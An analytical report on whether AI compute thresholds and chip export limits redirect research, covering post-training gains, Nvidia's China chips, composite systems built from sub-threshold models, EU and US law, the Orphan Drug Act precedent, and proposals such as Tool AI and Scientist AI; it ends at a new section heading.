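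When OpenAI scored its models on its own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Those losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37% and 40% for the correct token.

Reinforcement learning after pretraining can make a model much more capable without changing this score. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists losses for four OpenAI models alongside their scores on a capability index that Anthropic calculates.

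| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had better pretraining than GPT-4o, o1 or o3, but o1 and o3, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, were more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's improvement over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

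Post-training took little compute at first. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on top of V3, and by its own figures the extra work took 147,000 chip-hours, about 5% of what V3 had taken. In an experimental version called R1-Zero, reinforcement learning raised the score on a hard American school mathematics contest from 15.6% to 71.0%. Developers have since used far more compute for post-training. A forum post, *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, estimates that reinforcement learning had almost reached the scale of pretraining for xAI's Grok 4, and possibly for GPT-5.

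Inference compute adds to these gains. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) distinguishes between letting a model reason for longer and having it make several separate attempts. When R1-Zero answered each contest question 64 times and DeepSeek took the most common answer, the score rose from 71.0% to 86.7%. But the developer pays for training only once and for the extra attempts every time someone asks a question.

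Distillation can help a small model more than reinforcement learning does. DeepSeek tried both on a model with 32 billion parameters, which scored 47.0% on the same contest after reinforcement learning and 72.6% after training on R1's answers.

Better data and algorithms reduce the cost of pretraining itself. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of yearly data sets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better designs cut it by 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they cut compute by a factor of about 44, or 1.9 a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes three estimates of roughly 3 to 4 a year for AI models in general. Scale may explain part of the difference. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent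 algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements do little for small training runs and much more for large ones. A developer that keeps its runs small therefore gives up part of the benefit of those improvements.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much of recent progress comes from outside pretraining. Across 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, capability rose by 6.9 index points a year among models with equally good pretraining. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so methods outside pretraining account for about half of that improvement (95% interval 35% to 75%).

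### Pretraining stalled, then sped up

Citing OpenAI's data, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. GPT-4.5, a larger model, was the exception.

Pretraining progress then recovered. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI says its models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of 0.76, and it has since passed that level. At the old rate, reaching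 0.76 from GPT-4's 0.91 would have taken nearly seven years.

The timing counts against the idea that compute rules drove developers away from pretraining. Pretraining sped up just after the EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 and California's law took effect in January 2026. But a lower loss doesn't have to mean a bigger training run. If OpenAI achieved it by training more efficiently, the acceleration would also be consistent with a successful effort to save compute. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would largely settle whether the lower loss came from more compute or greater efficiency.

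gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a plainer explanation, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing capacity at once. If that is right, technical trouble caused much of the earlier turn to post-training, and bigger runs caused part of the recovery. The sharp bend could also be partly an artefact of the test. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, and that OpenAI admits the set of test data is small, though Mowshowitz doubts that it explains the bend.

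### Whether compute rules caused the shift

All of these methods are older than the first American compute threshold for AI models, which came in October 2023. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described distillation in its modern form in 2015. In early 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a post-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues trace the combination of reinforcement learning and extra inference back to the Go programs of 2016 and 2017. The law could still have encouraged later work on these methods, but it isn't needed to explain why anyone worked on them.

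President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order in January 2025, and no other American compute threshold applied until California's a year later. If the 10^26 threshold had been driving developers toward reasoning models, they should have made less use of that approach in 2025, but they released o3, Grok 4 and GPT-5 that year. This isn't a clean test, because the EU's lower threshold was still law.

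Small developers far from a threshold also turned to distillation and reasoning training. Ivanov's sample includes models with as few as 8 billion parameters. By the usual rule of thumb, a model that size would have to train on more than 200 trillion tokens to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so its developer gains nothing under the EU rule by saving compute.

The companies most exposed to the rules didn't change at the same time, either. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread begun in 2024, observes that progress at OpenAI roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, while Anthropic sped up similarly only in late 2025, although both companies faced the same laws throughout. The explanations offered for these speedups don't involve a regulatory threshold. nostalgebraist suggests that both came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later,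 while others attribute the second to AI agents helping with research.

The EU and California both count reinforcement learning toward a model's total compute, so developers get no closer to exemption by moving compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning. However, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that none of the main compute thresholds imposes duties based on the compute a model uses at inference. The laws therefore give developers some reason to favour longer reasoning at inference, but little reason to favour the compute-intensive reinforcement learning that makes it work well.

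If developers commonly kept models under thresholds to avoid regulation, some models should sit just below one, and DeepSeek V4 Pro may be an example. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) compares the start-up's training method with those of several open-weight models, and its figures imply that V4 Pro took about 8 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain, just under the EU threshold. But V3 had used about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and a developer whose training runs are growing has to pass through that range at some point. Post-training could also have taken V4 Pro over the threshold. Many of Anthropic's 2026 models, by contrast, were well below California's threshold, according to McCandlish.

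### The cost of serving users

Developers would have a financial reason to use efficient methods even without any law. At the chip prices assumed earlier, halving the compute for a run of 10^26 FLOP would save about $70 million, while the maximum fine under California's law is $1 million.

Serving users can cost more than training. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite Google's figure that inference took 60% of the energy the company used for machine learning between 2019 and 2021, before chatbots became popular. Inference takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, so a smaller model costs less each time someone uses it.

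Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens performs as well as one with 50 billion parameters trained on 6 trillion, and that users will run 100 trillion tokens through whichever model the developer chooses.

| | 100 billion parameters | 50 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training (FLOP) | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^24 |
| Serving (FLOP) | 20 × 10^24 | 10 × 10^24 |
| Total (FLOP) | 21.2 × 10^24 | 11.8 × 10^24 |

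The smaller model takes 50% more compute to train but 44% less overall. Developers make this trade. Patel and Han report that leading models train on up to 100 times as much data as would be best for training cost alone, to save on inference during reinforcement learning and deployment. A company trying to stay under a training threshold would do the opposite. This is probably the best evidence that serving costs influence model design more than the thresholds do.

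Reasoning training also produced large gains on the tasks developers targeted. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of its four measures around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was an index based on a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. Epoch AI can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of longer reasoning at inference, since both grew within the same few months.

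Developers' statements fit this account. Magic, an American developer under no export limit, says it works on efficiency because it doesn't have 100,000 chips and can compete only through better algorithms. No developer seems to have named a compute threshold as a reason for such work.

### Chips built to fit export limits

The clearest case in AI of designing a product to stay below a regulatory threshold concerns chips. In October 2022 the US government required a licence to export to China any chip that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 with slower links to other chips,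 and followed it with the H800 in 2023.

| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Made to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | No limit |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2022 rule |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | No limit |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | 2022 rule |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2023 rule |

The H800 calculated as fast as the H100 at the low precision AI uses, so the rule had reduced link speed but not processing speed, which mattered more. In October 2023 the government dropped the link-speed condition and added limits on processing power per unit of chip area. One of the new limits began at a score of 2,400. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368, and Nvidia restored the fast links.

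Bunching is unusually easy to see here. The products come from one company, their exact specifications are published, and those specifications changed when the threshold did. The A100 and H100, which are sold in other countries, also show what the company would have sold without the threshold.

Nvidia did little new research to make these chips, since it mostly slowed down or switched off parts of existing designs. But a rule aimed mainly at training led it to offer Chinese customers a chip better suited to inference, the H20. The H20 had only about 15% of the H100's processing power but roughly a fifth more memory bandwidth, which often limits how fast a chip can serve a finished model.

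In April 2025 the government began to require a licence for the H20 too, and that summer it agreed to grant licences in return for a share of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department loosened its policy further. It began to consider applications case by case for chips with a score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, which included Nvidia's H200. AMD's MI325X scores about 20,900, just under the new limit, but AMD launched it in 2024, so its score isn't evidence that AMD designed it to fit the limit. Officials seem to have set the limit to fit existing products.

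### DeepSeek and the argument from scarcity

Many people concluded from DeepSeek's success that the chip limits had forced Chinese developers to become efficient. DeepSeek's own papers partly support this, because they show that a rule on Nvidia's chips changed DeepSeek's research. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s in about two months. In a 2025 paper on V3's hardware, its engineers note that Nvidia had cut the H800's link speed to comply with regulation. The slow links made it inefficient to split each layer's arithmetic across several chips, so the engineers avoided doing this during training. They also set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing blocks to manage data traffic.

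A comparison with Meta also supports the argument. V3 used less than a tenth of the compute of the largest Llama 3.1 model, released five months earlier, and matched or beat it on most of DeepSeek's benchmarks. If efficiency improves three- or fourfold a year, five months of progress would account for less than a twofold difference. Meta had plenty of chips and chose a simple design that uses every parameter for every token. V3 uses a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token.

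But Google had published large models of that kind by 2021, before any limit on chips. DeepSeek's V2 paper, from May 2024, stresses savings in running the model as well as training it, including a 93% cut in the memory needed to keep track of a conversation. DeepSeek would have wanted that cut however many chips it had. Some of the efficiency of Chinese models may also come from other companies' work, since OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling OpenAI's models.

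Magic's comparison allows a rough check on how efficiently later models were pretrained. The table shows how many times more compute each model used than Magic's method would need to predict the same text equally well, so a lower number means greater efficiency.

| Model | Code | Research papers | Mathematical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (China) | 29 | 24 | 72 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (China) | 48 | 45 | 127 |
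| Kimi K2 (China) | 31 | 41 | 58 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia, US) | 47 | 35 | 15 |

The Chinese models are not well ahead of Nvidia's in efficiency, except perhaps on code. They should be if scarcity made developers efficient, because no company has better access to Nvidia chips than Nvidia. Magic also estimates that Kimi K3 was 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, while Meta's Muse Spark was 3.3 times as efficient as Kimi K2. Four models are a small sample, and the measure penalises any developer that trained a small model for longer to save on serving. The mathematics text came from Kimi K3, and this could favour models trained on similar material. Still, the estimates show little sign of a special Chinese advantage.

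A shortage of compute can also slow efficiency research, because finding a better method takes many trial runs. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, never money. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to less training compute and said it planned to scale up pretraining. The company evidently doesn't think efficiency can fully replace compute.

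It is uncertain how scarce chips really were. Ansari (2026) explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the controls alone can't ensure that chips stay with their declared buyers, or that restricted companies don't get equivalent computing power through the cloud. I think the limits led, at most, to particular engineering choices, such as how DeepSeek divided work among its chips. Most of the wider push for efficiency would probably have happened anyway.

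### A limit on an input and a duty on a model

Even if chip limits did make Chinese developers more efficient, compute thresholds wouldn't necessarily have the same effect. A developer that can't buy more chips can spend the money on better methods instead, whatever the size of its models. A threshold doesn't change the price or supply of chips. It has no effect on a developer planning a run of 10^24 FLOP, and it adds a fixed cost that a developer planning one of 2 × 10^26 can pay. Chip limits also produce bunching among chips, but they don't limit the total compute used to train a model, so they give developers no reason to cluster their models at any particular size.

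A proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist would redirect research more strongly than current rules or costs do. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues for using pretraining loss as a shared safety measure. As Kaplan describes the plan, each company would commit not to pass a limit, based on loss and other measurements, until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. If the limit were based on loss alone, companies couldn't pay to exceed it, so they would have a strong reason to shift their research. Kaplan objects that they would shift it to reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to gain capability.

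Ivanov calculates that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if the open-weight results hold for the leading companies. That estimate comes from a period when nobody faced a cap. Under a cap, researchers who now work on pretraining would probably switch to post-training and inference, which could speed up progress there.

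## Legal and technical analysis: AI systems assembled from models below the thresholds

A company can also gain capability by connecting several models to each other and to ordinary software, without training a larger model. A compute threshold may not cover the resulting composite AI system, even if it can do as much as a covered model. No study has measured whether the thresholds lead companies to build such systems, so the argument rests on legal texts and capability tests.

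### Models and systems in law

Under the EU's AI Act, a model is a component that becomes part of an AI system once someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built around a GPT model. Lawmakers first wrote the Act around systems with particular uses. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) recounts how they added separate rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared during the legislative process.

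The boundary between an AI model and an AI system is often vague. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents for *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*. They found that many of these sources define a model only by its relation to a system. They propose defining a model as a set of trained parameters and their architecture, and a system as one or more models, an interface, and the configuration that connects them. Under these definitions, a chatbot's standing instructions and the databases it searches belong to the system.

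The compute thresholds apply to individual models. A company could connect five models, each trained separately with 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Their training compute totals 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but no single model exceeds the threshold. Conventional search and checking programs in the system don't count toward it, because they aren't trained.

The Commission interprets "model" broadly. Under its guidelines (European Commission, 2025), whatever a developer makes from its own large training run, for example by distillation or by merging parameters, counts as the same model. A developer therefore can't escape its duties by selling a smaller version of a covered model. Meyers and colleagues point out that this interpretation doesn't apply when a different company does the distilling. The interpretation also doesn't treat separately trained models as one model merely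 because software links them.

### What a combination can add

AlphaGeometry, which researchers at Google DeepMind and New York University published in 2024, shows how large the gain can be. It combines a small language model with a program that deduces everything it can from the facts in a geometry problem. When the program gets stuck, the model suggests a point or line to add to the diagram, and the program tries again. The researchers tested it on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

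| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Deduction program alone | 14 |
| Deduction program with hand-written rules for adding points and lines | 18 |
| Deduction program with the language model | 25 |

The model has only 151 million parameters. By the usual rule of thumb, it would have to train on about 110 trillion tokens to reach even 10^23 FLOP, the EU's lower threshold. Its training compute is therefore almost no guide to what the whole system can do. But the method works because a program can check every step of a geometry proof, and many other tasks have no reliable checker. Coding is similar to geometry, since a computer can run the code. *Wider or Deeper?* (Misaki, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) found that a search method using this kind of feedback consistently beat repeated attempts without it on coding and engineering tasks.

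AlphaGeometry is also a specialized system with one model. Mixture-of-Agents, a 2024 system, is closer to the case that worries critics of compute thresholds. It combined the answers of six open-weight chat models, each probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. On a test in which an AI judge compares answers to everyday requests, it scored 65.1%, compared with 51.3% for the best of the six models and 57.5% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o.

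That test measures which answers a judge prefers, not whether a system can do difficult or dangerous things. Later researchers found that combining several answers from the single best model worked better than mixing different models, by 6.6 percentage points on the same test. Much of the gain may therefore come from extra inference compute rather than variety. The distinction matters little for the law, because neither extra inference nor variety changes how much compute anyone used in training.

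### How the EU rules apply to a composite product

Developers of component models keep their duties after someone builds the models into a product. But free and open-source models below the systemic-risk threshold are exempt from most of the documentation duties, so a company that combines several of them may learn little about how their developers built and tested them.

A company that combines other developers' models doesn't usually become a model developer itself. The Commission's one-third rule for modified models doesn't apply, because connecting unmodified models uses no training compute. However, if a developer has clearly ruled out the use of its model in the EU, a company that puts the model into a product there anyway takes on the developer's duties.

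The European Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk, and the model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive, according to the Commission's answers to common questions about the EU AI Act. The Commission can therefore address a modest model that becomes far more capable with the right software around it. However, it can only designate a model, so it would be harder to act on a combination in which no single component stands out.

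The duties of the company that sells the finished system depend mainly on what the system is used for. The Act bans some uses, such as harmful manipulation, and classes others as high-risk, including screening job applicants. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs, provide for human oversight and sign agreements with most of their suppliers. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed these duties to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

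Draft guidelines from May 2026 make it harder to avoid the high-risk rules by splitting up a product. If several AI systems feed into one decision, the Commission would treat them as a single system, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026). A general-purpose system could also count as high-risk if its maker doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains. The draft isn't binding, but unlike the compute thresholds, it applies to the whole product.

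Supervision is also split. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the Commission's AI Office supervises a system built on a general-purpose model if the same company or corporate group made both, with exceptions for areas such as policing and finance. If a company builds its product from other developers' models, the AI Office supervises the models and a national authority generally supervises the product. Each regulator may have only part of the information needed to assess the combined system.

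### Where the gap remains

The clearest gap in the EU rules concerns a general-purpose product whose component models all fall below the systemic-risk threshold and whose maker has excluded high-risk uses. Nobody has to test the combination for systemic risks, such as help with cyberattacks, before it goes on sale. If the product contributes to a death, its maker must inform the authorities once it has reason to believe that the product is dangerous. But Meyers and colleagues note that the developers of the component models have no duty to report serious incidents, and that the developers and the product's maker don't have to tell each other about such incidents.

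The gap is wider under the frontier-AI laws of California and New York in the United States, because both use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. California's SB 53 covers developers that train a model above that threshold, so a company that only combines other developers' models has no duties under the law. The table compares the EU's rules with California's, which are similar to New York's.

| Composite product | EU | California |
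|---|---|---|
| All components below 10^25 FLOP | No systemic-risk duties unless the Commission designates a component | No duties under SB 53 |
| Largest component between 10^25 and 10^26 | Systemic-risk duties for that component's developer | No duties under SB 53 |
| Largest component above 10^26 | Systemic-risk duties for that component's developer | SB 53 duties for that component's developer |
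| Any of these, used to screen job applicants | High-risk duties for the product's maker from December 2027 | Employment discrimination rules for the employer |

Other state laws regulate uses of AI regardless of training compute. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate, and California has required operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. These laws apply to composite products just as they do to others, but they address particular harms and don't require anyone to find out whether a general-purpose product could help with a cyberattack.

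Liability law covers more products than threshold-based rules do. A new EU directive treats software as a product if it is placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People injured by a defective AI product can seek compensation from its maker and, in some cases, from the maker of a defective component. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida ruled that a lawsuit over the Character.AI chatbot could proceed against both the app's maker and Google, which the plaintiff accused of supplying a component. The parties later agreed to settle, so the court never decided who was responsible.

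Courts may also blame the system instead of the model. Sun and colleagues describe a case in China in which a court convicted the developers of the AlienChat app of producing obscene material. The court held them responsible, not the developer of the underlying model, because the app's own components had elicited the obscene output.

The threat of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to test a combination of models even when no regulator requires it. This incentive is weaker for very large harms, because a small company can't pay the damages from a catastrophe. Victims may also struggle to prove which component was at fault, though they can usually sue the maker of the whole product.

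### Commercial reasons to combine models

No company seems to have said publicly that it chose a composite design for legal reasons, and there are plenty of commercial reasons to choose one. Meyers and colleagues mention the high cost of training large models, the advantages of specialised models for particular tasks, and the fact that small models can run on cheaper hardware. Some companies also prefer open models because they worry that a few large developers will later restrict access to their own models. These reasons would apply without any threshold, so growth in composite products would not by itself be evidence of redirection.

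Most companies that combine models would also save little directly by avoiding the threshold. If a company uses a covered model through its developer's online service, the systemic-risk duties fall on the developer. Switching to smaller models would save the company compliance costs only if the developer passed them on in higher prices. A company that trains its own models has a stronger incentive, since training several small models instead of one large one could spare it those duties.

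### How much the gap matters

Critics of component rules argue that the thresholds measure the wrong thing. Meyers and colleagues doubt that training compute would show whether an AI agent, which may combine several models and act on its own, poses a systemic risk. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the think tank members that supported their project, sell access to many developers' models and have an interest in how the law treats products built from them. Ansari cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who list reusing components from existing models as one way to reach frontier capabilities while staying below a threshold.

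The Commission's reasoning gives the critics some support. The Commission justifies the one-third rule for modified models partly by arguing that the original developer can't foresee how a large modification will change the risks. The original developer also can't foresee how the risks will change when another company connects an unmodified model to new tools and other models, but the one-third rule doesn't apply in that case.

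Others would reply that the strongest composite products still depend on a very strong model. If that model is above the threshold, its developer must already assess systemic risks, including those from using the model as an agent. *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (2025) offers some evidence for this dependence. Small open models from the Qwen family solved only 1% to 2.25% of a set of visual puzzles when they had one attempt to write a correct program. With extensive search, a 7-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4.1, but the best reasoning models still beat larger Qwen models that used the same search. The paper concludes that the underlying model limits what search can achieve, and that gains typically grow only with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points.

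This reply is more convincing in the EU than in California. A leading product probably contains a model above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but it may not contain one above California's threshold of 10^26, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models were below that.

The two sides also differ over what makes a system dangerous enough to regulate. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the standard rises as AI improves. A composite product that is always two years behind the frontier would never meet that definition. But if the danger lies in a fixed ability, such as finding serious flaws in widely used software, that product will eventually have it too. The regulatory gap then grows as models below the threshold improve, even if the strongest products always contain a covered model.

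Better tests could settle part of the disagreement. Evaluators could compare the best combination of models below the threshold with the best covered model, giving both the same tools and inference budget. Many published comparisons give the combination thousands of attempts and the large model only one, which exaggerates what combining achieves. Evaluators could also replace the covered model in a leading product with a smaller one and measure how much worse the product does on tests of dangerous abilities. A large drop would suggest that the regulatory gap is small for now, while a small drop would mean that the thresholds miss much of what the product can do.

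Incident reports that listed every model in a product would also help. If serious incidents regularly involved products with no covered component, the critics would have a strong case. But the law currently requires the least information about those products, so a lack of reported incidents would be weak evidence that they are safe.

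## Using regulatory categories to steer research toward safer designs

If lighter regulation attracts research, regulators can use it to encourage the designs they prefer. AI researchers have proposed lighter rules for systems that are narrow or don't act on their own, and the EU already has them for open-source models. The best-measured precedent is the US Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which rewards firms for developing drugs for rare diseases.

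### Rewarding drugs for rare diseases

In 1962 Congress raised the standard of evidence for new drugs. The review *Pharmaceutical policy and innovation for rare diseases* reports that this made development more expensive and that firms turned away from drugs with few potential buyers, which people began to call orphan drugs. *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization?* (Yin 2006) cites a count of only 10 rare-disease drugs reaching the market in the decade before the 1983 Orphan Drug Act.

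The law kept the approval requirement but made it cheaper to meet. It offered a tax credit for half the cost of clinical trials (since cut to 25%) and seven years in which no competitor could sell the same drug for the same disease. At first a firm had to show that its drug would be unprofitable. That was difficult and expensive, and firms barely responded. In 1984 Congress switched to a simpler test, which required only that the disease affect fewer than 200,000 Americans.

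In *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation*, Yin (2008) compared trials for long-recognised rare diseases with trials for diseases slightly too common to qualify, before and after the US Orphan Drug Act. The law raised the yearly number of new trials for rare diseases by an average of 68%. The increase lasted only among the more common of the rare diseases. For the rarest, it ended after a few years, probably because firms were finishing drugs they had shelved.

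Yin's model helps explain the difference. If every drug only just meets the FDA's standard, the number of drugs that firms can profitably sell for a disease is

N = √(tθ / F)

Here θ is the number of patients, t is how much patients lose by taking a drug that suits them poorly, and F is the fixed cost of developing a drug. If N is below 1, no firm enters. Trials make up about two-thirds of development costs, so a 50% credit on trial costs lowers F by a third. That raises N by about 22% and makes a first drug worthwhile for diseases with up to a third fewer patients than were needed before. A disease with a tenth of the necessary patients still gets no drug, because the credit cuts costs without adding customers.

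### Splitting common diseases to qualify

A firm with a drug for a disease that affects 250,000 people can seek approval for a subgroup of 150,000, claim the credit, and rely on doctors to prescribe the drug to everyone else. Yin calls this balkanization, and Herder (2017), in *What Is the Purpose of the Orphan Drug Act?*, calls it "salami slicing". Yin estimates that the practice accounts for about 25% of the trials the law generated. At least 10% were simply relabelled trials that firms would have run anyway for the whole disease.

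Dividing a disease into subgroups can also be scientifically justified, so Yin looked for signs that firms were doing it for the tax credit. Firms ran significantly more trials for subgroups of diseases just above the 200,000-patient cutoff, but they seldom divided diseases that were already rare, where doing so would have gained them nothing. Doctors also prescribed the resulting drugs far more often than the number of patients in the approved groups could explain.

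Genetic testing has since made the two motives harder to separate. Kesselheim, Treasure and Joffe (2017), in *Biomarker-Defined Subsets of Common Diseases*, found that 84 of the 229 new drugs the FDA approved from 2009 to 2015 had orphan status, and classed 13 of those as treatments for subsets of more common diseases. These drugs took a median of 4.6 years to go from first human trial to application, compared with 6.9 years for cancer drugs without orphan status, so the subsidy went to projects that were already quick.

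The count of 13 somewhat overstates the problem. Two of the drugs treat cystic fibrosis, which affects far fewer than 200,000 Americans, so their maker had no need to divide the disease into smaller groups. Others are for groups of patients whose disease is biologically different. For example, about 5% of non-small cell lung cancers have a rearranged ALK gene, and drugs that target ALK are meant for those patients.

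Kesselheim and colleagues suggest counting patients by the drug's target, so that an ALK drug would qualify only if fewer than 200,000 people had the ALK change across all cancers. Companies would then gain nothing by dividing patients by organ. But a drug for a rare cancer could fail to qualify because its target is common in other cancers.

*Ethical imperatives of timely access to orphan drugs* points out that a fixed count becomes stricter as the population grows, while the EU uses a proportion, 5 in 10,000. Congress has left the US limit for orphan drugs at 200,000 people, which was about 8.5 in every 10,000 Americans in 1984 and is about 6 today.

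### Lighter duties for narrow or passive AI

In the essay Keep The Future Human, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes sorting AI systems by autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre argues that the danger is greatest where all three are high, and calls systems outside that overlap "Tool AI". A system is strongly autonomous if it can carry out long tasks with little supervision, strongly general if it handles many tasks nobody trained it for, and strongly intelligent if it matches human experts at what it does best. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is intelligent but neither general nor autonomous.

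| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Strong in none of the three | No duties | No duties |
| Strong in one | No duties | Depends on risk and use |
| Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Approval of a safety plan | Safety case that guarantees a limit on risk, plus security and control requirements |
| Above 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP per second in use | Prohibited for now | Prohibited for now |

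A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its purpose. Aguirre would also make developers of systems that are powerful, general and autonomous liable for any harm the systems cause, even if the developers are not at fault, while developers of weak, narrow or passive systems would face ordinary liability.

Autonomy is the hardest of the three to test because a short program can turn a model that only answers questions into one that acts. Aguirre therefore counts a system as autonomous if someone could easily make it so. This closes that loophole, but few of today's strongest general models would then qualify as passive, since developers routinely run them as agents. The lighter category would mostly contain specialised systems.

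Narrow systems can be dangerous too, as a program that only designed viruses would be. Aguirre accepts that a tool isn't automatically safe and gives the chainsaw as an example. Companies are likely to object for a different reason, which is that they hope to sell autonomy and generality.

Aguirre also argues that good regulation changes the direction of innovation but not the amount. The medical device evidence suggests otherwise, because most of the research that followed lighter rules seems to have been new rather than diverted. But Aguirre's plan is meant to make companies abandon some work, at least temporarily. They would hold off building systems strong in all three properties until they could show they could control them.

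### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more specific design, "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict events without pursuing goals. Scientists could use it to speed up research, including on how to build more capable AI safely. It could also act as a guardrail by estimating the probability that an AI agent's proposed action would cause harm. Software would block the action if the estimate was too high.

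To favour the Scientist AI design, a regulator would need a property to check. One candidate, from *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), is that training never rewards the model for the effects of its answers on the world. Ordinary chatbots fail this condition because developers train them to give answers that human raters like. Under this condition, a developer could train a Scientist AI to predict an action's consequences, but couldn't choose between versions based on what happened when people used them.

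An inspector could look for this property in training records. Whether it makes the model safe is harder to establish. The 2026 paper proves that

probability of a dangerous model ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous models among untrained ones that fit the data equally well, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. The paper argues that R is tiny because causing serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training never rewards those errors. But nobody can calculate either number directly. Testers could disprove a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous models, but failing to find any wouldn't prove the claim.

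The proof also does not cover misuse, honest mistakes or any agent that someone builds around the predictor. The exclusion of agents matters for a legal category because a predictor can become an agent fairly easily. In April 2026 Bengio told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that one could ask the predictor which action would probably achieve both a user's goal and a safety goal, and then take that action. Bengio believes a modified training method can give such an agent the same guarantees. Until someone shows that, lighter rules should apply only to the predictor, not to every product that contains one.

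Wiblin reports that critics doubt the approach would be as solid in practice as on paper, and expect it to arrive too late to matter. Part of the problem is money, since LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to develop the design, had raised about $35 million, and a full-scale model would cost billions. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the framework a fundamental shift in how to develop safe AI, but the money saved on paperwork would cover very little of the cost of building it.

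### Safe harbours for evidence of safety

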